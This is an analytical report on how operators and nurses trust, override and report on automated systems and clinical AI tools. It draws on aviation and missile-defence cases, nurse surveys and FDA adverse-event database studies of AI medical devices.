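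In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but that the war had involved nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights. If a system mislabelled one in 10,000 of those flights as hostile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The number would be lower in practice because not every flight passed near a Patriot. Even so, it is dangerous for operators to trust the system as much as they would under constant attack when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

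The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with better displays, software and training. It also noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises. People had noticed and recorded the hazard, but nobody had properly fixed it, which puzzled the board.

### Three cases and opposite remedies

| | Who knew the machine's limits | Who could refuse it | Earlier warnings |
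|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS at Überlingen | Specialists knew it needed both crews to comply; manuals were contradictory | Either crew, and the Tupolev's captain did | Japan's near-collision, though the recommendations came too late |
| 737 MAX | Boeing; pilots didn't know MCAS existed | Pilots who recognised the fault in time | A Boeing engineer asked about reliance on one sensor in 2015; the previous crew's report was incomplete |
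| Patriot | Specialists knew more than crews, who had learned to trust it | Crews, within about a minute | Identification failures in training exercises |

The engineer's question comes from a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. In all three cases, someone had noticed part of the problem beforehand, but the warning didn't change what the crew had to work with. More reporting alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the military already knew that the identification equipment was unreliable.

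After Überlingen, regulators gave pilots less freedom to reject TCAS instructions, whereas after the Patriot losses the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down, and pilots now learn about it in training. These choices are consistent if authority should go to the person or system with the best information at the time. At night, TCAS has better data on an approaching aircraft than a pilot can get by looking, while a Patriot crew in contact with headquarters may know that a friendly aircraft is due.

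### The flights that nobody investigates

Investigators choose cases by their outcome, so accidents can't show how often people are right to trust a machine or to reject it. The crew of the flight from Bali overruled a faulty system and landed safely. Such a flight would normally leave only a puzzling entry in a maintenance log, but investigators studied this one closely because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Flights in which a pilot follows TCAS and passes safely above another aircraft also rarely become case studies.

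Hindsight also makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. Investigators know that the Tupolev's captain should have climbed, but at the time a controller was urgently telling him to descend while the collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. If a Patriot crew had waited to see whether a track would be reclassified and it was a real missile, they could have died, and an inquiry would then have asked why they hadn't trusted the system.

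The radar study includes advisories whether or not anything went wrong, so it avoids this problem. It shows that pilots often respond incorrectly and almost always survive, which nobody could learn from collisions. But it doesn't include what the pilots said to each other. Cockpit voice recorders normally record over old sound, and investigators keep the recording only after something serious has happened. There is therefore no count of how often a co-pilot has pointed out a climb advisory to a captain who then followed it.

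## Surveys and first-hand accounts from frontline staff

Cockpit recorders preserve few ordinary disagreements, but the people involved can describe them afterwards. Many hospital nurses, mostly in the United States, have described theirs in interviews, focus groups and surveys. Their accounts are some of the best evidence of what staff think they are allowed to do when they doubt an alert. They are much weaker evidence of how often such doubts arise, because people with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter or answer a survey.

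### Two sepsis alerts

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take the woman's vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

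The Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a 2025 Associated Press story, gives a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. She may have had both treatments. But if she needed some fluid, the alert may have correctly flagged her as seriously ill, and the mistake was in a protocol that prescribed the same large dose for everyone. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

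The alert gave the charge nurse a reason to insist, which made it harder for Hart to be heard. He objected anyway, presumably because he thought the fluid could kill the patient. A doctor was close enough to hear, which was partly luck. Neither article mentions an incident report, from which the hospital could have learned that its protocol needed an exception for dialysis patients.

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm hadn't allowed for her patient's leukaemia. She believed that the rules required her to draw blood unless a doctor waived them, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, which exposed the patient to a risk of infection and extra costs, and the test was negative.

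UC Davis replied that it recommends such tests after an alert but does not require them. It said a nurse who feels strongly that a test makes no sense should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. The hospital said it would discipline a nurse for overriding an algorithm only if the decision was "blatantly against standards of care".

The two accounts are similar in that a nurse with doubts is supposed to go to a doctor. They differ on whether the nurse needs the doctor's permission, but a nurse on a busy shift may not notice much difference. Nurses also still have some reason to worry about discipline, despite the hospital's promise. If a nurse skips the test and the patient does have sepsis, a manager could decide that skipping it was blatantly against standards.

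The policy may still have been sound despite the negative result. People with leukaemia are prone to severe infections, so a hospital might reasonably accept many unnecessary blood tests to catch one case of sepsis early. A blood test also does far less harm than flooding the lungs of someone whose kidneys have failed. This difference in harm could explain why Beebe complied and Hart refused, though they also had different colleagues, employers and personalities.

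### Objecting to the device before it arrives

Beebe could also object to a whole device, because she represented the California Nurses Association at UC Davis and the union's contract entitled her to a formal discussion before the hospital introduced new technology. In 2023 the hospital began piloting BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. BioButton is a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing.

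Beebe and other nurses asked how well the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers and that she felt they saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. Managers said the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke, but not slurred speech or difficulty waking, which appear earlier.

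During the pilot, nurses received alerts that vital signs had changed, but no specifics. Beebe often followed up and found nothing. UC Davis stopped using the sensors after about a year. Beebe said nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said that it had run the sensors alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage.

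The hospital's decision was consistent with the nurses' objections, but the pilot alone may have persuaded managers. Still, the union contract let nurses question the device without refusing an instruction at the bedside, and running it beside the old monitors made it possible to check whether the nurses were right.

An aid can also be useful even when nurses are right about its false alarms. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to check each one, which took them away from patients already at high risk. Kaiser said that care teams still made the decisions and that it rigorously tested and monitored its systems. If Mitchell's estimate is correct, the share of false alerts was lower than at Stanford, where it was 80 percent and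 the programme still seems to have helped patients.

### How many nurses said they could override

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, tried to count such disputes in a survey of 1,042 registered nurses. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2023 that 24 percent of them said AI had prompted them to make choices about patient care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. The union then asked the nurses whether they could override the algorithm.

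| Answer | Share of the 250 | Approximate number of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Could override it | 17% | 43 |
| Needed a doctor's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 85 |
| Could not override it | 31% | 78 |
| Remainder, not explained in the published figures | 18% | 44 |

The 78 nurses who said they couldn't override AI were 31 percent of those who reported a conflict with an algorithm, but between 7 and 8 percent of everyone surveyed. The other 792 nurses either had no such conflict or didn't mention one, so the survey doesn't show how much authority they had.

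The answers also reflect what nurses believed about the rules. Beebe would presumably have said that she needed permission, even though her hospital would have disagreed. A nurse who wrongly believes that an override is forbidden will still comply. A hospital could correct that belief with a clear memo, but removing a real prohibition requires a change of policy.

Nurses needed a doctor's approval for many decisions long before hospitals had AI, so the 85 who needed permission might have had to ask for it under a paper protocol too. To find out what the algorithm changed, the union could have asked the same nurses whether they could depart from an ordinary protocol they thought was wrong for a patient.

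Another problem is that the published summary doesn't explain how the union recruited the nurses. The union has campaigned to protect nurses who disregard automated advice, and Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces. Its supporters may have been more likely than other nurses to answer the survey and to remember a conflict with an algorithm.

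The survey also doesn't count nurses who followed bad advice without noticing it was bad. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Such a nurse would have no conflict to report. If automation bias became more common, the 24 percent could fall, and AI would appear to be causing fewer problems.

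In 2024, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses and union members. Where hospitals used software to predict patients' outcomes or risk of complications, 40 percent of nurses said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Where devices assessed things like pain and wounds from images or sound, 29 percent said they couldn't change the result.

A nurse who can't edit a low score can still override it by leaving it in the record and calling the doctor. A hospital may have good reasons for preventing edits, since it can't check how well a model performs if staff have altered its predictions. But the uncorrected score stays visible, and a doctor can cite it against the nurse. A hospital could avoid both problems by letting nurses record their own assessment beside the machine's.

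### A third were less willing to report a near miss

Hardly any surveys ask nurses whether AI has affected their willingness to report. Black Book Research, a healthcare market research firm, asked 202 nurses about this in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 33 percent were less willing to report a near miss, 38 percent felt safe overriding AI, and 65 percent felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system.

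A sample of 202 nurses is small. Even if Black Book had drawn them at random, the margin of error on the 33 percent would be

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 202) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 26 to 40 percent. This covers only chance differences between one random sample and another, and not the possibility that nurses with complaints were more likely to take part.

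Black Book's respondents seem unusual, since 77 percent of them used AI within health records and decision support. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 44 percent of 2,240 US nurses used AI in another 2026 survey, and that 13 percent named clinical decision support as a use. In a third survey, described in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (Nurse.org, 2026), 25 percent had used AI at work in the past month. The figure was 15 percent in intensive care, although many hospitals run automated alerts there.

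Some of this gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may not think of that as "using AI", but may count it when a pollster asks about AI inside the health record. Black Book may also have reached more nurses at hospitals that use a lot of AI. In either case, its 33 percent figure shouldn't be applied to nurses in general.

AI may also have made some of the other 67 percent more willing to report near misses, for example because software drafts the report for them. The published results don't give that share, so they don't show the net effect. Nurses who feel less willing to report may still file just as many reports. The 62 percent who didn't say they felt safe overriding AI may include people who were unsure or had never wanted to override it.

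### How being watched could suppress reports

Monitoring could explain why nurses become less willing to report incidents even if the aid's advice is good. Systems that advise staff often also record what they do, such as when a nurse opened an alert and what the nurse did next. Suppose a nurse nearly gives a patient a double dose, for reasons unrelated to the aid, but notices in time. If the nurse files a report, a manager may check the shift's records and find that the nurse wrote up notes an hour late and dismissed two alerts within seconds.

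Because of those records, the nurse's report would not only admit one mistake but also draw attention to everything else that happened on the shift. In the earlier inequality, this raises *C*, the personal downside of speaking up, for all near misses, including those that don't involve AI. It doesn't increase the harm that a report might prevent.

According to TechTarget, 71 percent of Black Book's respondents said the systems' records could be traced to an individual nurse, and 51 percent said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. Fifty-six percent said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. A nurse who charted late because a patient was dying might reasonably doubt that managers would give that explanation much weight.

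If this explanation is right, nurses who feel watched should be less willing to report than nurses who don't. The published percentages can't test this because they don't show how many nurses gave both answers. About 131 of the 202 nurses felt watched and about 67 were less willing to report. Since these add up to less than 202, the two groups could contain entirely different people, but it is also possible that every nurse who was less willing to report felt watched. Black Book could settle this by publishing a table that combines the two answers.

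Monitoring can also encourage reporting. Pilots gain little by keeping quiet about a collision-avoidance (TCAS) advisory that others can see, and in the United States they usually gain immunity by reporting their own mistakes. A nurse's near miss is usually easier to hide. If a nurse draws up a double dose and throws it away, the computer may have no record of it, so the nurse is still safer keeping quiet. Most hospitals also can't offer anything like the pilots' immunity.

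Staff can also respond by changing what the system records. Just over half of Black Book's respondents said they had altered the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 49 percent used workarounds to reduce alerts. These changes could harm patients if a nurse visits the wrong person first to meet a time limit. They could also make aids such as CONCERN, which rely on nurses' visits and notes, less accurate.

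In comments to the White House science office, the union National Nurses United (2023) described hospitals that combine data from staff badges, cameras, phones and health records to track nurses through a shift. It argued that constant tracking discourages nurses from pushing back against dangerous management practices, because they can't tell who is monitoring their conversations.

The evidence in those comments is thin. The union wrote that employers frequently use such tracking to support unfounded discipline, but in the same document it wrote that it knew of no specific case in which the technology had played a part in action against an employee. Nurses might still fear that use of the data, even if it has never happened. Managers who don't intend to use the records that way could say so in writing.

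The monitoring explanation also calls for a different remedy. For a nurse who fears the records, a rule keeping them out of performance reviews might help a great deal, while a more accurate model would do little. A hospital group could test this by introducing the same aid on many wards, applying the rule to a random half, and comparing the share of near misses that staff report.

### Sixteen nurses and a scheduling system

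The most detailed recent accounts are in *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026), by Katie Wells and Tina Park of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Between April and June they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, according to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, and about 60 nurses attended a workshop in September. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United.

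Much of the report concerns Timpani, which HCA Healthcare uses to schedule nurses at more than 130 hospitals. It forecasts each hospital's staffing needs 30 days ahead. One participant, a psychiatric nurse in Missouri whom the researchers call Luke, said nobody at his workplace could change the schedules. A team in Nashville controlled them, and staff could contact it only through the Timpani app.

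HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients need it. It also said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the software's effects, and that its roughly 100,000 nurses get 98 percent of their shift preferences.

HCA is right that 16 nurses can't show how common a problem is, and Wells and Park acknowledge this. But one nurse's account can show that someone on the front line doesn't know of any way to override a schedule, which is a problem even if a way exists. The 98 percent figure doesn't address Luke's complaint, because a ward can give every nurse the shifts they asked for and still have too few nurses on a Saturday night.

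HCA could help settle the dispute by publishing how often local managers change a schedule and how long this takes. If managers make thousands of changes a month, Luke's experience is probably unusual. If they make almost none, they may be unable to use their authority in practice, or the schedules may be good enough not to need changes. Surveys of the managers could show which explanation is right.

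On December 2, 2026, nurses protested in Tampa against HCA's contracts with Palantir, which helped develop the Timpani software. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that a union survey of 256 nurses who use it found that the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir did not comment on the protest but had previously called the union's claims baseless. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota, said that nurses often push back about unsafe staffing and that the software had left gaps at busy times. If so, these nurses were speaking up readily but had difficulty finding someone who would act on what they said.

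### Nurses who say AI gives them more choice

Other surveys are more favourable. Elsevier, a publisher that also sells AI tools to clinicians, surveyed 692 nurses as part of a worldwide poll between December 2025 and February 2026. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports that 53 percent of the nurses said AI tools gave them more choice and 51 percent said the tools empowered them, but only 42 percent found them trustworthy.

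The results may differ partly because the surveys concern different tools. In Elsevier's poll, 40 percent of nurses used clinical AI tools to search medical literature, and nurses can close a search tool when they want. Hart and Beebe dealt with alerts that came with a protocol. The same nurse could truthfully say that AI gives her more choice when she looks up a drug but less when an alert flags a patient's record.

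Staff who have used the tools also tend to view them more favourably. In Nurse.org's survey, 53 percent of nurses who used AI trusted it to support safe care, compared with 12 percent of those who didn't use it. Using AI may build trust, or nurses who already trust it may be more likely to use it. Either way, survey results can vary widely with the share of AI users in the sample.

Even in Elsevier's sample, 41 percent of nurses said that decisions about AI rarely or never reflected nurses' views, according to *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption* in Becker's ASC Review. Only 19 percent of doctors thought that nurses' views went unheard. Doctors and managers who don't realise that nurses feel ignored are unlikely to go looking for their objections.

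### Whether open teams take up new technology

A culture of speaking up may also make teams readier to adopt new tools. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses' *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports that candour correlated strongly with readiness to take up new technology and clinical practices in *Silence Kills 2.0*, a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and healthcare administrators.

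In the survey, 89 percent of the most candid tenth of teams look for ways to improve care and feel empowered to propose better practices, compared with 32 percent of less candid teams. Some summaries misreport this as a difference in AI adoption. A team could look for and propose improvements without using any AI, and might well propose getting rid of a bad alert.

A large difference is also unsurprising, because feeling able to propose a new practice is close to being candid. Comparing the most candid teams with the least candid also produces a bigger gap than comparing typical teams would. One of the survey's two sponsors, Crucial Learning, sells communication training, so it has an interest in showing that candour helps teams.

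Unlike the AI surveys, *Silence Kills 2.0* can be compared with an earlier survey. In 2005, 10 percent of respondents said they spoke up when they saw colleagues doing something potentially harmful. In the new survey, 32 percent did. Hospitals introduced many electronic alerts and risk scores in those two decades, so the rise is evidence against the simple claim that such technology steadily silences staff. It doesn't show that the technology helped, because training, attitudes to hierarchy and the mix of respondents may also have changed. Speaking up might have risen further without the alerts.

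In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a multinational consulting firm to test whether psychological safety is associated with using AI. Of these employees, 56 percent used AI tools in their work. Each additional point on the psychological safety scale was associated with 30 percent higher odds of using AI (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 49 percent). Among employees who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it.

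Thirty percent higher odds is a smaller effect than it sounds. If 56 percent of people use AI, the odds are 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27. Raising these by 30 percent gives 1.65, which corresponds to 62 percent of people. A full point is also a large difference, since most employees' scores were within about 0.6 of the average. (The paper describes the scale as having seven points in one place and five in another, so it is hard to tell how safe the average employee felt.)

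The finding may not carry over to safety-critical work, because consultants choose whether to open an AI tool, while nurses usually can't opt out of a hospital's alerts. Reich and colleagues also didn't ask whether employees challenged the AI's output or reported its mistakes. They surveyed people only once, so using AI might have made some employees feel safer, or a good manager might have encouraged them to use AI and also made them feel safe.

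Still, the result is a reason for caution when comparing teams that chose an aid with teams that didn't. If open teams adopt aids first, they will have better speaking-up scores even if the aid has no effect. An aid that slightly discouraged people from speaking up could then look harmless, or even helpful.

### Asking before the aid arrives

None of the nurse surveys about AI covered the same staff before and after an aid was introduced. In Black Book's survey, only 38 percent felt safe overriding AI, but perhaps no more would have felt safe departing from a paper protocol. People also find it hard to challenge each other. In *Silence Kills 2.0*, only 53 percent of those who saw a colleague make a mistake confronted the person directly and fully expressed their concern.

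Asking staff to recall how they felt before the aid is a poor substitute for surveying them at the time, because a nurse who is angry about the new system may remember the old days as more open than they were. A hospital could ask the same questions before the launch and a year later, on wards that get the aid and on similar wards that don't. Suppose the share of staff willing to report near misses falls from 70 to 58 percent on wards with the aid, and from 70 to 66 percent on the others. If nothing else differed between the wards, the aid would account for about 8 points of the 12-point fall.

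Such a survey would need more people than Black Book's. If the hospital compared two random samples of 202 nurses, and about a third of each were unwilling to report, the margin of error on the change between them would be about 9 points, so a real change of 8 points could easily go undetected. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 680 nurses in each round, and more if the hospital also wanted to compare wards. Surveying the same nurses both times would reduce the number needed, but the hospital would then need a way to link their answers, which staff who already feel watched may not trust.

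Air traffic control is in a better position to do this. Many European organisations already have their controllers' answers to EUROCONTROL's safety culture questionnaire, so one that introduces an AI assistant could compare answers from before and after.

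## What incident databases reveal and miss

Incident databases record what people actually reported, while a nurse answering a survey about near misses can at best predict what they will do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the largest such database for medical devices. At least four teams have searched it for problems with AI, and each found only a few hundred reports over many years. This means either that AI devices rarely go wrong or that most of their errors are never reported to the database.

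### From a bad output to a usable report

Suppose an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. The hospital will get a usable report only if the doctor notices the omission, knows that AI wrote the draft, thinks the error is worth reporting, finds a place on the form to mention AI and feels safe enough to send it.

Many errors go unreported because nobody notices them. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the hospital group MedStar Health, as saying that his organisation's evaluations of AI scribes found several errors in each patient visit. In simulations where doctors answered patients' messages using an AI draft that contained an error, 75 percent of the doctors missed it.

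Staff who notice an error may not connect it with AI. MedStar's reporting system lets them report that AI was involved, but Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. A nurse who sees a wrong dose on a screen, for example, may assume that a pharmacist typed it. Patients and families often spot harm early, but they rarely see the AI tools used in their care, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026).

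Users also can't always tell whether there is anything to report. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a device that predicts an 80 percent chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This isn't necessarily a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80 percent to a hundred patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it, but a doctor who sees three of them can't know that. Doctors may also ignore a triage tool they find useless, and people don't usually think of uselessness as a reportable fault.

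The form may then have no suitable category. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA's problem codes group AI with other software. A wrong prediction and a frozen screen can therefore be filed under the same code.

Finally, the person has to feel safe reporting, and a third of the nurses in Black Book's survey said that AI had made them less willing to report a near miss. Most of these obstacles existed before AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, lists reasons why problems with medical devices in general go unreported: people don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting isn't customary.

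Small losses at each step add up. Suppose staff notice 60 percent of bad outputs and then get through the other four steps 50, 50, 80 and 70 percent of the time. The share that ends in a usable report is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.08

or 8 in 100. If the hospital removed all fear of reporting, this would rise to 12. If staff always knew when AI was involved, it would rise to 17. These percentages are invented, but they show why a just culture policy alone may not produce many more reports about AI.

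The steps also fail in different ways. A doctor who doesn't notice the missing allergy, or is afraid to report it, leaves no record. A doctor who doesn't know that AI wrote the note may still file a report, but the hospital will probably count it as a documentation error. Investigators could find some of these misfiled reports by checking which software was in use at the time.

### What four searches of the FDA's database found

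The FDA's database doesn't record whether a device uses AI, so each research team had to make its own list of AI devices. The lists affect both how many reports a team finds and which devices appear most often. The smallest search found 266 reports, 184 of them about a single mammography machine. The largest found 943, and the most common source was a system for identifying microbes.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 691 devices and found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death). All of these events involved 36 devices, and the other 655, or 95 percent, had no reports.

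A device with no adverse event reports isn't necessarily safe. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, and 26 of those 40 had no adverse event on file. In some of these cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own tests and fixed it before anyone had an accident to report. But a hospital that checked only adverse event reports would have found no warning about most of the recalled devices.

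When a report does exist, it often has too little detail to show whether AI contributed to the problem. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to 25.2 percent of the events, and that another 34.5 percent of the reports had too little information to tell. The share of events to which AI contributed could therefore be as high as about 60 percent, or much lower.

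Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 and found that basic facts were missing more often for AI devices than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

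The location matters especially for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. The software version matters too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9 percent of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates. If a report doesn't give the version, engineers may not be able to tell whether they have already fixed the fault.

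### Four harms for every near miss

Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite the analysis of 266 reports covering 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16 percent (43) described actual harm and 4 percent (11) described near misses, or about four reports of harm for each near miss.

A healthy reporting culture should produce more reports of near misses than of harm. Joyce and colleagues note that near misses often outnumber adverse events, and they are usually less painful to admit. Suppose staff catch nine dangerous errors for every one that hurts a patient. The 43 harms would then imply 387 near misses, of which the database would contain only 3 percent.

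However, the FDA's rules would produce few reports of near misses even if every hospital had an excellent culture. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause one of these if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. Individual doctors and nurses don't have to report anything to the FDA. If software calculates an excessive insulin dose and a nurse stops it, the FDA will learn of it only if the nurse or the hospital reports it voluntarily, or if the manufacturer hears about it and decides that it must be reported. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and the other 14 were voluntary.

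The ratio of near misses to harms also depends on how a near miss is defined. The analysis counted only events in which someone stepped in to prevent harm. It classed another 175 reports as hazards, meaning problems that could cause harm in different circumstances. Counting those as near misses too gives more than four for every harm, which looks much healthier. But many of the hazards were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. The database has very few cases of a person stopping a bad recommendation, although these would best show whether staff still challenge the machine.

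The reporting rules may also explain a second finding. Only 18 of the 266 reports attributed the problem to how someone used the device, but 10 of those 18 involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 that attributed it to the device itself. Harm was therefore about four times as common in reports of user error. But manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, while harmless user errors usually go unrecorded, and this alone could make user errors look more dangerous than they are.

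Manufacturers also have an interest in what counts as a user error. In five of the reports, people having a heart attack had checked a consumer heart monitor, which showed a normal rhythm. The device wasn't meant to detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer called these use errors, but one patient had delayed seeking help because of the reading. Elish's moral crumple zone can apply to patients as well as staff.

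User errors made up only 7 percent of the 266 reports, but Ren and colleagues found that use-related deviations were the most common trigger for recalls of AI devices. Although the studies may define use differently, the contrast is another reason to doubt that the reports reflect what usually goes wrong.

### Why a device with more reports may be safer

Two types of product account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined. One is the system for identifying microbes, with 319 reports, and the other is Dario, a home blood glucose monitor, with 275. (The paper says that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of the reports, but its own table gives the four most-reported product types only 82 percent, so the 98 percent figure is probably a mistake.)

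Babic and colleagues stress that these totals don't show that either product is dangerous. The manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of the Dario reports described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. The only two deaths in the collection were of Dario users, and in both cases the family member who called the company did not suggest that the device was to blame.

By contrast, only two reports concerned a platform that sends hospital staff alerts about patients' vital signs. According to both, the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

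A fair comparison of devices requires knowing how often people use each one. Suppose patients have used one device 10 million times and filed 275 reports about it, while hospitals have used another 20,000 times and filed 2. The first has 27.5 reports per million uses and the second has 100. The FDA's database doesn't record the number of uses, so nobody can calculate these rates from it alone. Even with that number, the rates would depend on how willing people were to report.

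Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have substantially changed a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results. These measures make sense for errors that appear only across many patients, such as a miscalibrated score, which no nurse could report from the bedside. But they wouldn't replace reports from staff, who may be the only people to see that an alert was wrong because the patient had just climbed the stairs.

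### Regulators in other countries

Researchers can't easily get better data from other countries. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators as they stood in May 2025. Most didn't label devices that use AI, partly because the standard naming systems for medical devices have no terms for it. The FDA instead keeps a separate list by hand, but Ong and colleagues doubted whether some of the listed devices belonged there.

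Access was another problem. The public couldn't search the adverse event systems in China and India, and Singapore opened its system only to manufacturers and health professionals. The European Union had planned but not yet launched a shared module for safety reports, so each member country kept its own records. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were usually in separate databases, and the same product could have different names in different countries.

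Ong and colleagues compared searching these databases to driving in severe fog, where "we can see enough not to hit a truck" but can't see smaller objects. This seems about right, since people will probably notice a fault that injures many people in the same way but overlook a slight increase in missed diagnoses at a few hospitals.

Trials of decision aids could fill some of the gap because researchers can decide in advance what to record, but they seldom collect the data needed. Of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, only two planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

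### What safety leaders don't know

ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people in 2026, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

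The 35 percent may be the most worrying figure, because these people's job is to know what goes wrong in their organisations. Many of them don't treat patients, so they depend on what staff tell them and won't know that AI was involved if staff can't tell.

The survey is small, and ECRI doesn't explain how it chose the respondents. It also counts people rather than errors, so a director who heard of fifty bad outputs counts the same as one who heard of one. If the 9 percent all belong to the 31 percent, then another 22 percent of respondents had met only errors that, as far as they knew, hadn't reached a patient or affected care. They would outnumber the 9 percent by more than two to one. Hospital leaders do seem to hear about near misses with AI, even though few of these near misses are reported to the FDA.

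### New ways to report

ECRI has since added AI to its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that dates from 1972. Staff can report a suspected AI error whether it reached a patient or someone caught it first. Engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. When they identify a hazard, they also warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

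Replying to people who submit reports could matter as much as confidentiality, since staff who never hear back may stop reporting. ECRI's announcement has no figures yet on how many AI reports the service receives. That number will depend partly on whether people know the service exists.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, takes a similar approach in its joint guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, announced on September 17, 2025 (CHAI, 2025), has seven elements, one of which is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of safety events that involve AI. Under the guidance, hospitals should record unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update, including near misses, just as they record other safety events. They should then send the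 details to an independent organisation without identifying the patient or the hospital.

The guidance favours voluntary reporting because new regulation might hold back innovation. It recommends using existing channels, such as Patient Safety Organizations, which collect confidential reports from many hospitals. It also mentions a Health AI Registry that CHAI was planning. Pooling reports could reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once.

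Blinding protects the hospital from outsiders more than it protects a nurse from a manager, because the nurse usually files an internal report first and the hospital removes the names before passing it on. A nurse who doesn't trust the hospital won't file that report, so the hospital will have nothing to pass on.

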